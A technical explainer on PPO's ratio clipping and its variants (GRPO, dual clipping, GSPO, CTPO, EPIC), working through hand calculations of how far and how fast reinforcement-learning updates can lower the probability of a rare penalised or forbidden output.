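# PPO ratio clipping and how fast a forbidden output can be suppressed

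## What is PPO, and where does its clipping act?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives scores for them and shifts towards those that scored well. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Language-model developers then adopted it for training on human feedback. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ChatGPT was trained with a variant of PPO. Several algorithms now in use keep PPO's central device, clipping. Clipping limits how much the training objective can gain from making one sampled action more or less likely, even when that action is very bad.

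### Scores, tokens and advantages

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over the next action. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action as the next token. In its setup, the reward is zero at every step before the end, when the whole sequence of generated tokens, called a *completion*, receives a single number. This number may come from a reward model, a second network that scores completions, or from a program that checks whether an answer is right.

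Training uses the raw score indirectly, through the *advantage*. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) defines the advantage as the total reward expected after taking a given action in a given state, minus the total reward expected from that state before an action is chosen. The advantage is positive when the action turned out better than expected and negative when it turned out worse. PPO in its original form trains a separate network, the value function, to estimate the expected reward before the choice, so each token can get its own advantage.

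The simplest training rule, the policy gradient, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to its advantage, or to lower it if the advantage is negative. An advantage of −1,000 therefore pushes the log-probability down a thousand times as hard as an advantage of −1.

### Why trainers reuse a batch

The standard policy gradient method takes one gradient step (one small change to the parameters) per batch of samples, then discards the batch. Generating a new batch for every step takes a lot of compute. Reasoning models can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per problem, and Lambert describes generation as the main bottleneck in training them. Trainers therefore want to take several steps on each batch.

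The batch records what the old policy did, but the first step changes the policy slightly, so every later step uses outdated data. Schulman and colleagues report that repeating the plain update on the same data often produced "destructively large policy updates".

Part of the repair is a correction factor, the *ratio*:

w = (probability of the action under the policy in training) / (probability of the action under the policy that produced the sample)

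Multiplying each advantage A by its ratio w reweights the old samples to represent samples from the new policy. But the objective, the average of wA over the batch, does not limit how far the ratio can move. The best ratio is 0 for an action with negative advantage and as large as possible for an action with positive advantage, even if the advantage comes from a single lucky or unlucky sample.

PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), dealt with this by putting a ceiling on the *KL divergence* between the old and new policies. KL divergence measures the difference between two distributions as an average log ratio of their probabilities:

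KL(old ‖ new) = Σ old(a) · log( old(a) / new(a) )

with the sum running over all possible actions a. It is zero when the distributions agree. Swapping old and new gives a somewhat different number, and both versions turn up in practice. *Total variation* is a simpler measure, half the sum of the absolute differences |old(a) − new(a)|. It equals the amount of probability mass that someone would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

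The same probability ratio corresponds to a much smaller total variation and KL divergence when an action is rare. Suppose one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the other tokens absorb the difference proportionally. The ratio is 0.8, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is about 0.02. If a rare token's probability instead falls from 0.00001 to 0.000008, the ratio is again 0.8, but the total variation is 0.000002 and the KL divergence is about 0.0000002. A limit on ratios is therefore equally strict for common and rare tokens, while a limit on KL divergence barely constrains the rare ones.

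Schulman and colleagues wanted TRPO's stability with a simpler method, and limiting the ratio achieved this. They compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With no limit on the ratio, the average score was −0.39, worse than acting at random, because one task, a running robot called half cheetah, went very badly. With clipping at 20%, the average was 0.82. Penalties on KL divergence scored in between, with the best at 0.74.

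Results for language models are similar but less uniform. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with two gradient steps per batch. Removing the ratio as a correction factor but keeping the clipping made little difference, whereas removing the clipping made training unstable. However, one variant of the algorithm, with smaller updates per sample, stayed stable without clipping for the 300 steps of the test.

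### The clipped objective and its four cases

For each sampled action, PPO maximises

min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is the ratio forced into the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the *clip range*. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual span. The value has lasted: Thinking Machines, the company behind the model-training service Tinker, fixes both edges at 0.2. With that setting the clip range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and there are four cases.

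| Advantage | Ratio w | Term in the objective | Gradient | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | up to 1.2 | wA | not zero | training raises its probability |
| positive | above 1.2 | 1.2A | zero | no further push |
| negative | 0.8 or more | wA | not zero | training lowers its probability |
| negative | below 0.8 | 0.8A | zero | no further push |

Each edge of the clipping range applies to only one sign of the advantage. An action with negative advantage has no upper edge, so if updates for other samples have raised its ratio to 1.5, the objective still pushes its probability down. The minimum in the formula ensures this. Clipping alone would flatten the objective on both sides of the range, leaving no gradient to bring the ratio back. Hugging Face's course page *Visualize the Clipped Surrogate Objective Function* states that training updates on a sample if its ratio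 is inside the range, or if it is outside and the advantage points back towards the range.

There is a shorter way to write all this. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, proves that the objective equals

min( wA, A + ε|A| )

Clipping w to the range and then multiplying by A is the same as clipping the product wA to the interval from A − ε|A| to A + ε|A|. PPO then takes the smaller of wA and its clipped version, which removes the lower bound and leaves only the upper one. Each term starts at A because the ratio starts at 1, so no sample can raise its own term by more than 20% of the size of its advantage.

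A penalty makes the advantage negative. With an advantage of −1, the term rises from −1 at a ratio of 1 to −0.9 at 0.9 and −0.8 at 0.8, then stays at −0.8 as the ratio falls further. With an advantage of −1,000, it rises from −1,000 to −900 to −800 at the same ratios, then stays there. The larger penalty has a thousand times the slope inside the range, so it weighs far more against the other samples in the batch, but both terms go flat at a ratio of 0.8.

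Liu points out that any ratio at or below 0.8 is an equally good solution for a penalised action considered alone. The term is flat in that range, so it doesn't hold the ratio at 0.8, and a single update can move it well below.

### One allowance per round

PPO alternates between sampling and training. One *round* consists of drawing a batch of samples from the current policy, computing the advantages, and then training on that batch. An *epoch* is one pass over the batch within the round, and a *minibatch* is the slice of the batch that feeds one gradient step. In the robotics experiments of Schulman and colleagues the policy acted for 2,048 timesteps, after which training ran for ten epochs in minibatches of 64. With a single simulated robot supplying the data, that makes 320 gradient steps per round. (Usage varies. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of teaching documentation,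 applies the word "epoch" to the entire round.)

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the sampled actions, their old probabilities and their advantages stay fixed throughout a round. All the epochs in a round therefore share one 20% limit, measured from the same old probability. If a penalised token's ratio reaches 0.8 in the second epoch, its own term contributes no gradient in epochs three to ten unless other updates push the ratio back up. When the round ends, the new policy becomes the old policy and every ratio returns to 1. In the next round, the token's probability can fall by another 20% from its new value before clipping acts again.

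If a penalised token's probability falls exactly to the edge of the clipping range in each round and stops there, ten epochs in one round leave it at 80% of its original value, whereas ten rounds leave it at about 11% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). A round lowers the probability this way only if the model produced the token in it, and a rare output may be missing from many rounds.

Clipping cannot act on the first gradient step of a round because the two policies are still identical at that point. Every ratio is 1, so the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. Clipping can act from the second step onwards, but many language-model runs take only one step per round, and Zhang and colleagues stress that clipping never acts in such runs. Lambert puts common practice at one to four gradient steps per batch, with exceptions such as DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models that takes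 16.

In real systems, the ratio starts slightly away from 1 if the trainer takes the old probabilities directly from the software that generated the text. That software and the training software can compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Some systems also generate and train at the same time on separate machines, so the samples are already somewhat out of date when they reach the trainer.

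### GRPO, and the size of a penalty

Much current training of reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO is PPO with a different way of getting advantages. It keeps the clipped objective but drops the value function, which for a language model is typically another network of about the same size. Instead the policy writes a group of completions to the same prompt, and each completion's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the completion receives that same number, the harmless tokens along with the harmful ones. (GRPO also includes a penalty on KL divergence from a fixed reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. That is separate from any limit on movement within a round.)

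Dividing by the standard deviation can erase the size of a penalty before clipping acts. The *DeepSeekMath* run used groups of 64 completions. If 63 completions score 0 and one disastrous completion scores −1, that completion's advantage is about −7.9. If it scores −1,000 instead, its advantage is still about −7.9, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the penalty. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, preserves the thousandfold difference, with advantages of about −0.98 and −984. PPO can be run with or without rescaling. Lambert's example code rescales advantages across the batch but marks the step as optional.

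A developer who wants a catastrophic output to count for more than a clumsy sentence can choose an algorithm that keeps the full size of the penalty. Clipping is then a second obstacle, because a larger penalty has a stronger effect only until the ratio reaches 0.8. Penalties of 1 and 1,000 both stop having an effect there, which may limit how quickly training can remove a rare catastrophic output.

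## How far can one update lower the probability of a penalised action?

PPO sets no fixed limit on how far one round can lower an action's probability, although descriptions of the algorithm often suggest that it does. Lambert writes that under the clipped objective the update is "at most pushed by an epsilon distance away" from a ratio of 1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* says more carefully that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further but puts no hard bound on the change in the parameters. A penalised action can therefore overshoot, meaning that its ratio ends the round outside the clip range. A downward overshoot is welcome if the aim is to get rid of a forbidden output.

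### The gradient for one penalised sample

For a negative advantage the clipped objective has a simpler form, which Abdi, Malakoutian and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics*, wrote down while training a simulated spine with 210 muscle actuators:

A · max(w, 1 − ε)

Since A is negative, training raises this term by making the maximum smaller, and the maximum can't fall below 1 − ε.

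The old probability is fixed, so the gradient of w is w times the gradient of the action's log-probability. For one penalised sample, then:

- gradient = A · w · ∇log π(a), if w is above 1 − ε
- gradient = 0, if w is below 1 − ε

Here ∇log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that raises the action's log-probability fastest. Because A is negative, the update moves the parameters in the opposite direction. This downward push has strength |A| at a ratio of 1 and weakens slightly as the probability falls, to 0.9|A| at a ratio of 0.9. When the ratio reaches 0.8, the push drops from 0.8|A| to zero.

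### A first step can jump past the limit

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a round. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the size of this step therefore depends on the optimiser and the steepness of the unclipped objective, and that the step can move the policy arbitrarily far outside the clipping range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that without constraints a single gradient step can push the ratio far from 1, then introduces clipping as a substitute that takes less computation than a hard constraint. Clipping does not remove that risk from the first step of a round.

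A hand-calculated example illustrates how much one update can lower a probability. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and gives the forbidden one a probability of 0.01. The policy has one adjustable score, a *logit*, for each action, and the softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The forbidden action comes up once, with advantage A, and the trainer takes one step of plain gradient ascent on the logits with step size η.

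The log-probability of the forbidden action has a gradient of 0.99 in its own logit and −0.99 in the other. The step therefore lowers the forbidden logit by 0.99η|A|, raises the other by the same amount and widens the gap by 1.98η|A|. The new ratio is

w = 1 / (0.01 + 0.99 · e^(1.98η|A|))

| Step size × penalty | Ratio after one step | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| 0.114 | 0.80 | 0.0080 |
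| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.0037 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |

With a product of 0.05, clipping works roughly as people expect. Repeated steps on the same sample lower the ratio to 0.91, then 0.83, then 0.76, where the gradient is zero and the ratio stops changing. Even here, the ratio ends slightly below the clipping range, because the third step starts inside it, at 0.83. With a product of 1, the first step lowers the ratio to 0.14, and later steps on that sample have no effect.

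The size of the penalty affects how far the ratio falls past the 20% limit, but only through the step that crosses it. At a step size of 0.05, the ratio ends the round at 0.76 with a penalty of 1 and at 0.14 with a penalty of 20. The action's rarity makes little difference, since the same penalty of 20 gives about 0.135 when the forbidden action has a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred.

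Having only two actions exaggerates the effect, because the whole compensating increase goes to one other logit. If the remaining 0.99 of the probability is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, each of their logits barely moves, and a product of 1 gives a ratio of about 0.37.

Real training also limits the jump in several ways. Normalising the advantages, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes as the default for GRPO, shrinks extreme penalties. Gradient-norm clipping scales down the whole batch's gradient when its length passes a threshold, and the Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. Engstrom and colleagues found that OpenAI's standard implementation uses a gradient-norm threshold of 0.5 and cuts rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10, so a penalty of 1,000 would count as 10 at most. In the two-action example,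 a threshold of 0.5 with a step size of 1 would leave the ratio at about 0.50 after the first step, whether the penalty was 1 or 1,000.

Adam can also increase overshoot, because its momentum may keep the parameters moving in the old direction for some steps after the sample's own gradient has vanished. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios as low as 0.007 in one robotics benchmark with ε = 0.1, so damping doesn't prevent overshoot altogether.

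### When the penalised action has become more likely

Clipping never weakens the push against a penalised action whose ratio other samples have raised above 1. The push grows in proportion to the ratio, so at a ratio of 5 it is 5|A|. This helps suppress a forbidden output, but it can also wreck a training run. Ratios get very large most easily for rare tokens, because the ratio divides by the token's old probability. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, and if its advantage is negative, its term in the objective is 100 times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1.

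Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this at Tencent while training an agent for the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their system collected samples on a very large number of machines, so the policies that produced the samples could differ considerably from the one in training. Their remedy, *dual-clip PPO*, adds a floor under the objective when the advantage is negative:

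max( min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), cA )

The constant c is greater than 1, and they used c = 3 with ε = 0.2. Abdi and colleagues proposed nearly the same cap in the same year, with an adjustable upper edge.

The floor removes the penalty above a ratio of 3, rather than just capping its strength, because the term then equals 3A whatever the ratio is and its gradient is zero. *UP* (2026), a paper on asymmetric clipping, likewise lists no remaining capacity to lower a token's probability once the ratio passes c. A forbidden action whose probability has more than tripled since it was sampled therefore gets no downward push from that sample. If every round uses fresh samples, the loss is temporary, because the penalty applies again the next time the action is sampled. In a system like Tencent's, where samples may be well out of date on arrival, a ratio can start above 3 and the penalty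 may never act.

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives an example with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5. The objective term is −5 in standard PPO, −3 with dual clipping at c = 3, and −1.2 in Liu and Chen's variant, which caps the ratio at 1.2. They describe these as three sizes of update, but by their own derivation a capped term has no gradient, so the second and third updates are both zero.

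Ye and colleagues' agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but their ablation experiments never tested dual clipping alone, so they don't show how much the cap helps ordinary training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives more direct evidence. The team saw sudden spikes in the loss that led to collapse, particularly in larger models, and traced many of them to the missing upper limit. They set a cap of 4, deliberately above 1 + ε to allow large moves away from bad answers, and report that training became much more stable. They also clipped gradient norms at 0.1 to limit other instabilities.

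Liu and Chen isolated the effect on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Average accuracy was 34.5% with both plain GRPO and dual clipping at 3. Capping the ratio at 1.2 for negative advantages raised it to 37.7%. They argue that the cap helps because GRPO gives sound reasoning steps in a failed answer the same negative advantage as the errors, and a few tokens in those steps then receive very large updates. In their GRPO run, only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40.

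The case for a cap therefore rests on tokens that didn't deserve their penalty, but the cap applies equally to tokens that did. Developers can choose whether to use one. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses dual clipping to train web-browsing agents, while Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists the cap as an optional setting, with standard one-sided clipping if it is left unset.

### What exact maximisation would do

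Overshoot can result from maximising the clipped objective exactly, as well as from taking large steps. Liu worked out the maximising policy in the notes on PPO's clipping function, and its ratio can be far below 0.8.

For a penalised action considered alone, the objective is the same at every ratio at or below 0.8. But probabilities must sum to 1, so other actions gain whatever probability the penalised action loses. If those actions have positive advantages and their ratios are still below the limit of 1.2, moving more probability to them from the penalised action still raises the objective.

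In another hand calculation, a good action has probability 0.9 and advantage +1, a bad one has probability 0.1 and advantage −9, and ε is 0.2. The average advantage is therefore zero. The objective weights each action's term by its old probability.

| New probability of the bad action | Its ratio | Ratio of the good action | Good action's part | Bad action's part | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
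| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.02 | 0.92 | −0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.24 |
| 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.11 | 1.00 | −0.72 | 0.28 |

The clipped objective is 0.20 when the bad action's ratio is 0.8, and it rises to its maximum of 0.28 when the bad action's probability reaches zero. Below a ratio of 0.8, the bad action's term stays at −0.72, but the good action's term keeps growing because its ratio reaches at most 1.11, which is too low to be clipped.

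Liu's general result uses λ, the amount the objective would gain per unit of extra probability if some were available. It also uses A⁺, an action's average advantage over its samples, with negative values counted as zero. With no other penalty in the objective, an action's optimal ratio is 0 whenever λ is greater than its A⁺. In the example, λ is 1 because each extra unit of probability on the good action would add 1 to the objective. The bad action never has a positive advantage, so its A⁺ is 0.

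In *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an objective that, unlike clipping, requires every ratio to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Under that constraint, the best policy in the example lowers the penalised action's probability only to 0.08. They also find that a policy can't always move every good action to the upper limit and every bad one to the lower limit, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If a good action has probability 3/4 and a bad one 1/4, ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 would give probabilities that add up to 1.1.

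Their practical algorithm replaces the flat part of PPO's objective with a slope leading back to the target. It generally matched or beat PPO and GRPO in their tests. But it seems worse than PPO for removing a forbidden output, because it would push a ratio that had jumped to 0.14 back up towards the limit, while PPO's flat part would leave it at 0.14.

Exact maximisation removes a penalised action completely when that action is rare. Suppose there are two actions and the good one has a positive advantage. If the bad action's probability starts below 1/6, the good action can absorb all of it without the good action's ratio passing 1.2. A forbidden output with a probability of one in 100,000 is far below that threshold.

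The incentive to keep lowering the probability once the ratio is below 0.8 is very weak, however. In the example, moving probability from the bad action to the good one gains 10 per unit while the ratio is above 0.8 (the good action's 1 plus the avoided 9), but only 1 per unit below it. If the advantages average zero, the fraction of the incentive that remains below 0.8 equals the bad action's old probability, which is a tenth here and would be one part in 100,000 for an action at 0.00001. A handful of gradient steps won't get close to the theoretical optimum. For rare outputs, the drop on the step that crosses 0.8 probably matters much more than the slow decline afterwards.

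### When the limit returns

The leak depends on where the advantages are centred. Subtracting 2 from both advantages in the example makes them −1 and −11. Stopping at a ratio of 0.8 now scores −1.80 and eliminating the bad action scores −1.88, so the maximiser stops exactly at 0.8. Going further would lower the objective because the good action's advantage is now negative and its probability would rise. In the ordinary policy gradient, adding a constant to every advantage leaves the expected update unchanged, but Liu shows that clipping breaks this invariance. In this example, a value function that overestimates the expected reward by 2 would be enough to restore the limit.

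Noise can also restore it. The same action may score differently from one sample to the next, for example because later events differ. When the ratio is below 0.8, samples with a negative advantage have no gradient, but samples with a positive advantage still push the probability up. Liu proves that, for one action considered alone, if both positive and negative advantages occur, the best ratio lies within the clip range, and is at its lower edge when the average advantage is negative.

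Once the probabilities have to sum to 1, a few positive samples may not be enough to keep the optimum above zero, because A⁺ has to be at least as large as λ. Suppose the bad action in the original example, where λ is 1, scores +10 in 5% of its samples and −10 in the rest. Its average is still −9 and its A⁺ is only 0.5, so the optimum remains zero. If it scores +10 in 20% of samples and −13.75 in the rest, the average is again −9, but A⁺ is 2 and the optimum rises to a ratio of 0.8. A catastrophic action that the grader penalises every time has an A⁺ of zero, so this kind of noise does not stop its probability from falling to zero.

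The other condition is a penalty on KL divergence from the old policy, with a weight β. For one action alone, this too keeps the best ratio inside the clip range. With the sum to 1 in force, Liu finds "leaky" clipping: the optimum stays inside the range if β is large enough and slips below it otherwise. In the original example, without noise, the bad action's optimal ratio below the range is

1 / (0.9 · e^(1/β) + 0.1)

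and it falls short of 0.8 until β reaches about 4.1. The next table, again a hand calculation, compares this with the same KL penalty and no clipping.

| Weight β of the KL penalty | Optimal ratio with clipping | Optimal ratio without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Clipping lets the ratio fall below 0.8 but still prevents much of the suppression. At β = 1 the optimum keeps 39% of the bad action's original probability, whereas the unclipped objective would keep 0.005%. Once the ratio is below 0.8, the penalty of 9 stops pushing it down, and only the good action's advantage of 1 opposes the KL penalty. At β = 50 clipping makes no difference, because the KL penalty alone keeps the ratio above 0.8.

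A penalty weight of 4.1 is very high for language-model training, where normalised advantages are often around 1 in size. *INTELLECT-2* used a weight of 0.001. In GRPO, the penalty also normally pulls towards a fixed reference model, so at the start of a round it doesn't hold the ratio near 1 as Liu's penalty does.

Ratios usually stay moderate for other reasons. Liu notes that every ratio starts at 1 and tends to stay fairly close during training, and that the actions share a network, so a large change for one sample disturbs others. Schulman and colleagues saw the combined effect in the first policy update for a simulated hopping robot. Along the line from the old parameters to the new ones, the clipped objective peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02. That figure is for the whole batch, and the probability of a single rare action can change a lot without affecting it much.

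## Does a limit on each token limit a whole completion?

PPO and GRPO usually clip each token's ratio separately, but what a developer wants to remove is a completion. The probability of a completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. Its ratio is therefore the product of the token ratios:

W = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_L

where L is the number of tokens. If every token's ratio falls to 0.8 in a round and stops there, the completion's ratio is 0.8^L, which is about 0.012 for 20 tokens and about 2 × 10^-10 for 100. By this arithmetic, one round could all but erase a forbidden completion without any token leaving the clip range.

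### Why the product overstates the reduction

A gradient step changes a sampled token's own logit in proportion to one minus its probability, so nearly certain tokens hardly move. In the two-action example above, the step that takes a token with probability 0.01 to a ratio of 0.80 leaves a token with probability 0.99 at a ratio of 0.99998. Many tokens in text are nearly certain, such as those in the second half of a long word, and they barely change the product of the ratios.

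A bigger problem is that a model can give the same harmful answer in many wordings. Suppose a model nearly always refuses a dangerous request, but with probability 0.001 it begins with "Sure" and then complies. Training penalises one compliant answer of 100 tokens, and every token's ratio falls to 0.8. That exact answer is now about five billion times less likely, but the chance that the model complies has fallen only from 0.001 to 0.0008, because the later tokens lose their probability to other wordings of the same answer. The limit on how far the probability of harm falls depends on the number of tokens at which the model could switch to a harmless answer. With one such token, the probability falls to 0.8 of its previous value, and with three it falls to 0.8^3, or about 0.51.

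Such forks are most likely at early tokens, which *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls "critical branching points". The paper addresses stability. PPO's objective ignores how a change at one token alters the text that follows, and in the paper's bound on the resulting error, a token's weight grows with the number of tokens still to come. The paper's method, CPPO, therefore sets stricter limits on early tokens than on late ones. It also caps the average change over the text so far.

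CPPO measures change by total variation, so suppressing a rare harmful opening token barely counts toward the limit. The limit would bind on such a token only if the probabilities of other tokens at the same position, or earlier in the text, had changed a lot.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that limits on single tokens can't control a long completion. For 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each position and a maximum reward of 1, the classical bound on the objective's error is 1,677. Their own bounds reduce this to between 4.1 and 8.2, which is still too loose to guarantee any improvement. They propose dropping a whole completion from the update if the KL divergence at any position exceeds a threshold. A forbidden completion could then lose its entire penalty because of one unrelated token.

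### One limit for the whole completion

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate token limits with a single limit on the completion. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed it at Alibaba's Qwen team, which used it to train its Qwen3 models. GSPO keeps GRPO's advantages but computes one ratio per completion:

s = W^(1/L) = exp( average of log w over the L tokens )

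The objective is the same as PPO's, but with s in place of w. The root makes s a kind of average token ratio, which keeps long and short completions on a similar scale. The root also requires a much narrower clip range, which the Qwen team set from 1 − 0.0003 to 1 + 0.0004. For a completion of L tokens, the lower edge implies a limit of 0.9997^L on the ratio of the whole completion.

| Length in tokens | Completion's ratio if every token stops at 0.8 | Completion's ratio at GSPO's lower edge |
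|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^-10 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 10^-97 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 10^-969 | 0.05 |

GSPO is far stricter if all the tokens' probabilities move together. If only one token's probability changes, the completion's ratio equals that token's ratio, and which limit is stricter depends on the completion's length. GSPO's edge is then above 0.8 for completions shorter than about 740 tokens and below it for longer ones.

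GSPO corrects for outdated samples over the whole completion because, Zheng and colleagues argue, the reward is also given to the whole completion. They regard the token ratio as mostly noise because it is computed from a single sampled token. The noise is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. In a 48-layer model of this kind, one gradient update changed roughly 10% of the experts active for the same text, and token ratios fluctuated sharply.

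"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, splitting each batch into four minibatches. GRPO had a tuned clip range of 0.8 to 1.27 and needed an extra procedure, Routing Replay, which reuses the old policy's choice of experts. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, and changing the clip ranges didn't remove the gap. With the same compute, GSPO still reached higher training accuracy and scores in mathematics and programming.

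Zheng and colleagues take this as further evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. It also shows that a training run can lose many of its samples to clipping and still learn well on average. This is only weak evidence that training would still suppress a rare forbidden completion. When clipping removes one wrong answer to a mathematics problem, many other wrong answers in the batch give much the same training signal, but the forbidden completion may be the only one in its batch.

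If training makes one pass over four minibatches, each completion contributes to just one gradient step, and clipping either removes that contribution or leaves it unchanged. A forbidden completion in the first minibatch always gets its full penalty, since every ratio is still 1. In a later minibatch, it gets no penalty if earlier updates have already lowered its token probabilities by more than 0.03% on average.

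How easily that can happen depends on how much ratios ordinarily drift during training. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured this drift over 217,454 completions in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*. The logarithm of W had a standard deviation of about 0.03 times the square root of the completion's length. If the drift is centred on zero and roughly normal, short completions fall below GSPO's lower edge more often than long ones, with a hand calculation giving about 46% of 100-token completions and about 16% of 10,000-token ones.

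Clipping W without the root has the opposite bias. Mao and colleagues tested this with a baseline they call RLOO, whose lower edge was 0.6 at any length. By the same calculation, about 5% of 100-token completions fall below that edge, compared with 43% of 10,000-token ones. In their runs, RLOO's answers eventually became extremely long and full of padding. They suggest that clipping removed the penalties on long wrong answers, so the model never learned to limit the length of its answers.

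This is the closest case in these studies to a clipped penalty failing to suppress an unwanted behavior, but the explanation is only a conjecture. When the team widened RLOO's clipping range to between 0.05 and 21, rewards didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Widening the range evidently wasn't enough to fix the method, though that comparison measured rewards rather than length.

The paper's method, FSPO, lets the logarithm of W move by up to 0.03 times the square root of the completion's length, so that clipping affects short and long completions about equally. The lower limit on W is 0.74 for 100 tokens, 0.39 for 1,000 and 0.05 for 10,000. On an 8-billion-parameter model without separate experts, FSPO's best checkpoint averaged 49.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.7% for GRPO and 47.0% for GSPO. GSPO's advantage over GRPO may therefore depend on the kind of model,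 although each method was run with only one random seed.

### Limits on the text so far

Several methods from 2026 use a ratio between the token's and the completion's. For the token at position t, they start from the prefix ratio, the product of the token ratios from the beginning up to and including t:

w₁ · w₂ · … · w_t

In the policy gradient, a token's contribution should reflect how likely the new policy is to reach that point in the text and then choose that token. GRPO's ratio leaves out the probability of reaching that point. The full product W includes it, but also includes the ratios of all later tokens. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that these later ratios average 1 and so add only noise. They also prove that the prefix ratio, which is the product up to and including the current token, gives an unbiased gradient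 when the token advantages are exact.

CTPO clips the prefix ratio at a lower edge of exp(−0.025√t), where t is the token's position, because the spread of the ratio's logarithm grows with √t. A fixed range of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the growing range raised the average score from 55.7% to 58.8%, compared with 55.5% for GSPO and 54.6% for GRPO. But its lower edge for the first token is 0.975, much stricter than PPO's 0.8. If each term pushes only on its own token, as in the CTPO paper's provably unbiased estimator, a harmful first token is no longer pushed down once its probability has fallen by 2.5%.

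In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) narrow the clipping range for later tokens. Their method, TAPO, takes the t-th root of the prefix ratio, because the raw product varies too much in long texts, and shrinks the lower allowance from 0.2 at the first token to 0.0003 at the last. A harmful first token therefore has the same limit as in PPO. They object that GSPO clips well-behaved tokens together with badly behaved ones, and that its averaging can hide a large local shift. In their tests with the rooted ratio, a fixed allowance of 0.2 was too loose for late tokens, while 0.0003 was too tight for early tokens and slowed learning. Removing clipping led to sudden collapse.

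For rare outputs the most interesting rule is in Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*. EPIC allows a prefix ratio r to fall until

r − 1 − log r = 0.0005 · t / p

where p is the geometric mean of the old probabilities of the tokens up to t. The left side is a prefix's contribution to the KL divergence before weighting by its probability, so the rule is looser for improbable prefixes. For a first token with probability 0.5 the lower edge is about 0.96. At a probability of 0.01 it is 0.72, at 0.001 it is 0.30, and at one in 100,000 it is below 10^-20, which is no limit in practice.

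The exemption fades quickly at later positions, because the geometric mean averages one rare token with many likely ones. If the first 99 tokens each have probability 0.9 and the 100th has probability 0.00001, the lower edge is 0.69. Li and colleagues chose the geometric mean because the raw probability of the prefix shrinks at every token, which concentrated clipping near the start and left later positions effectively unclipped.

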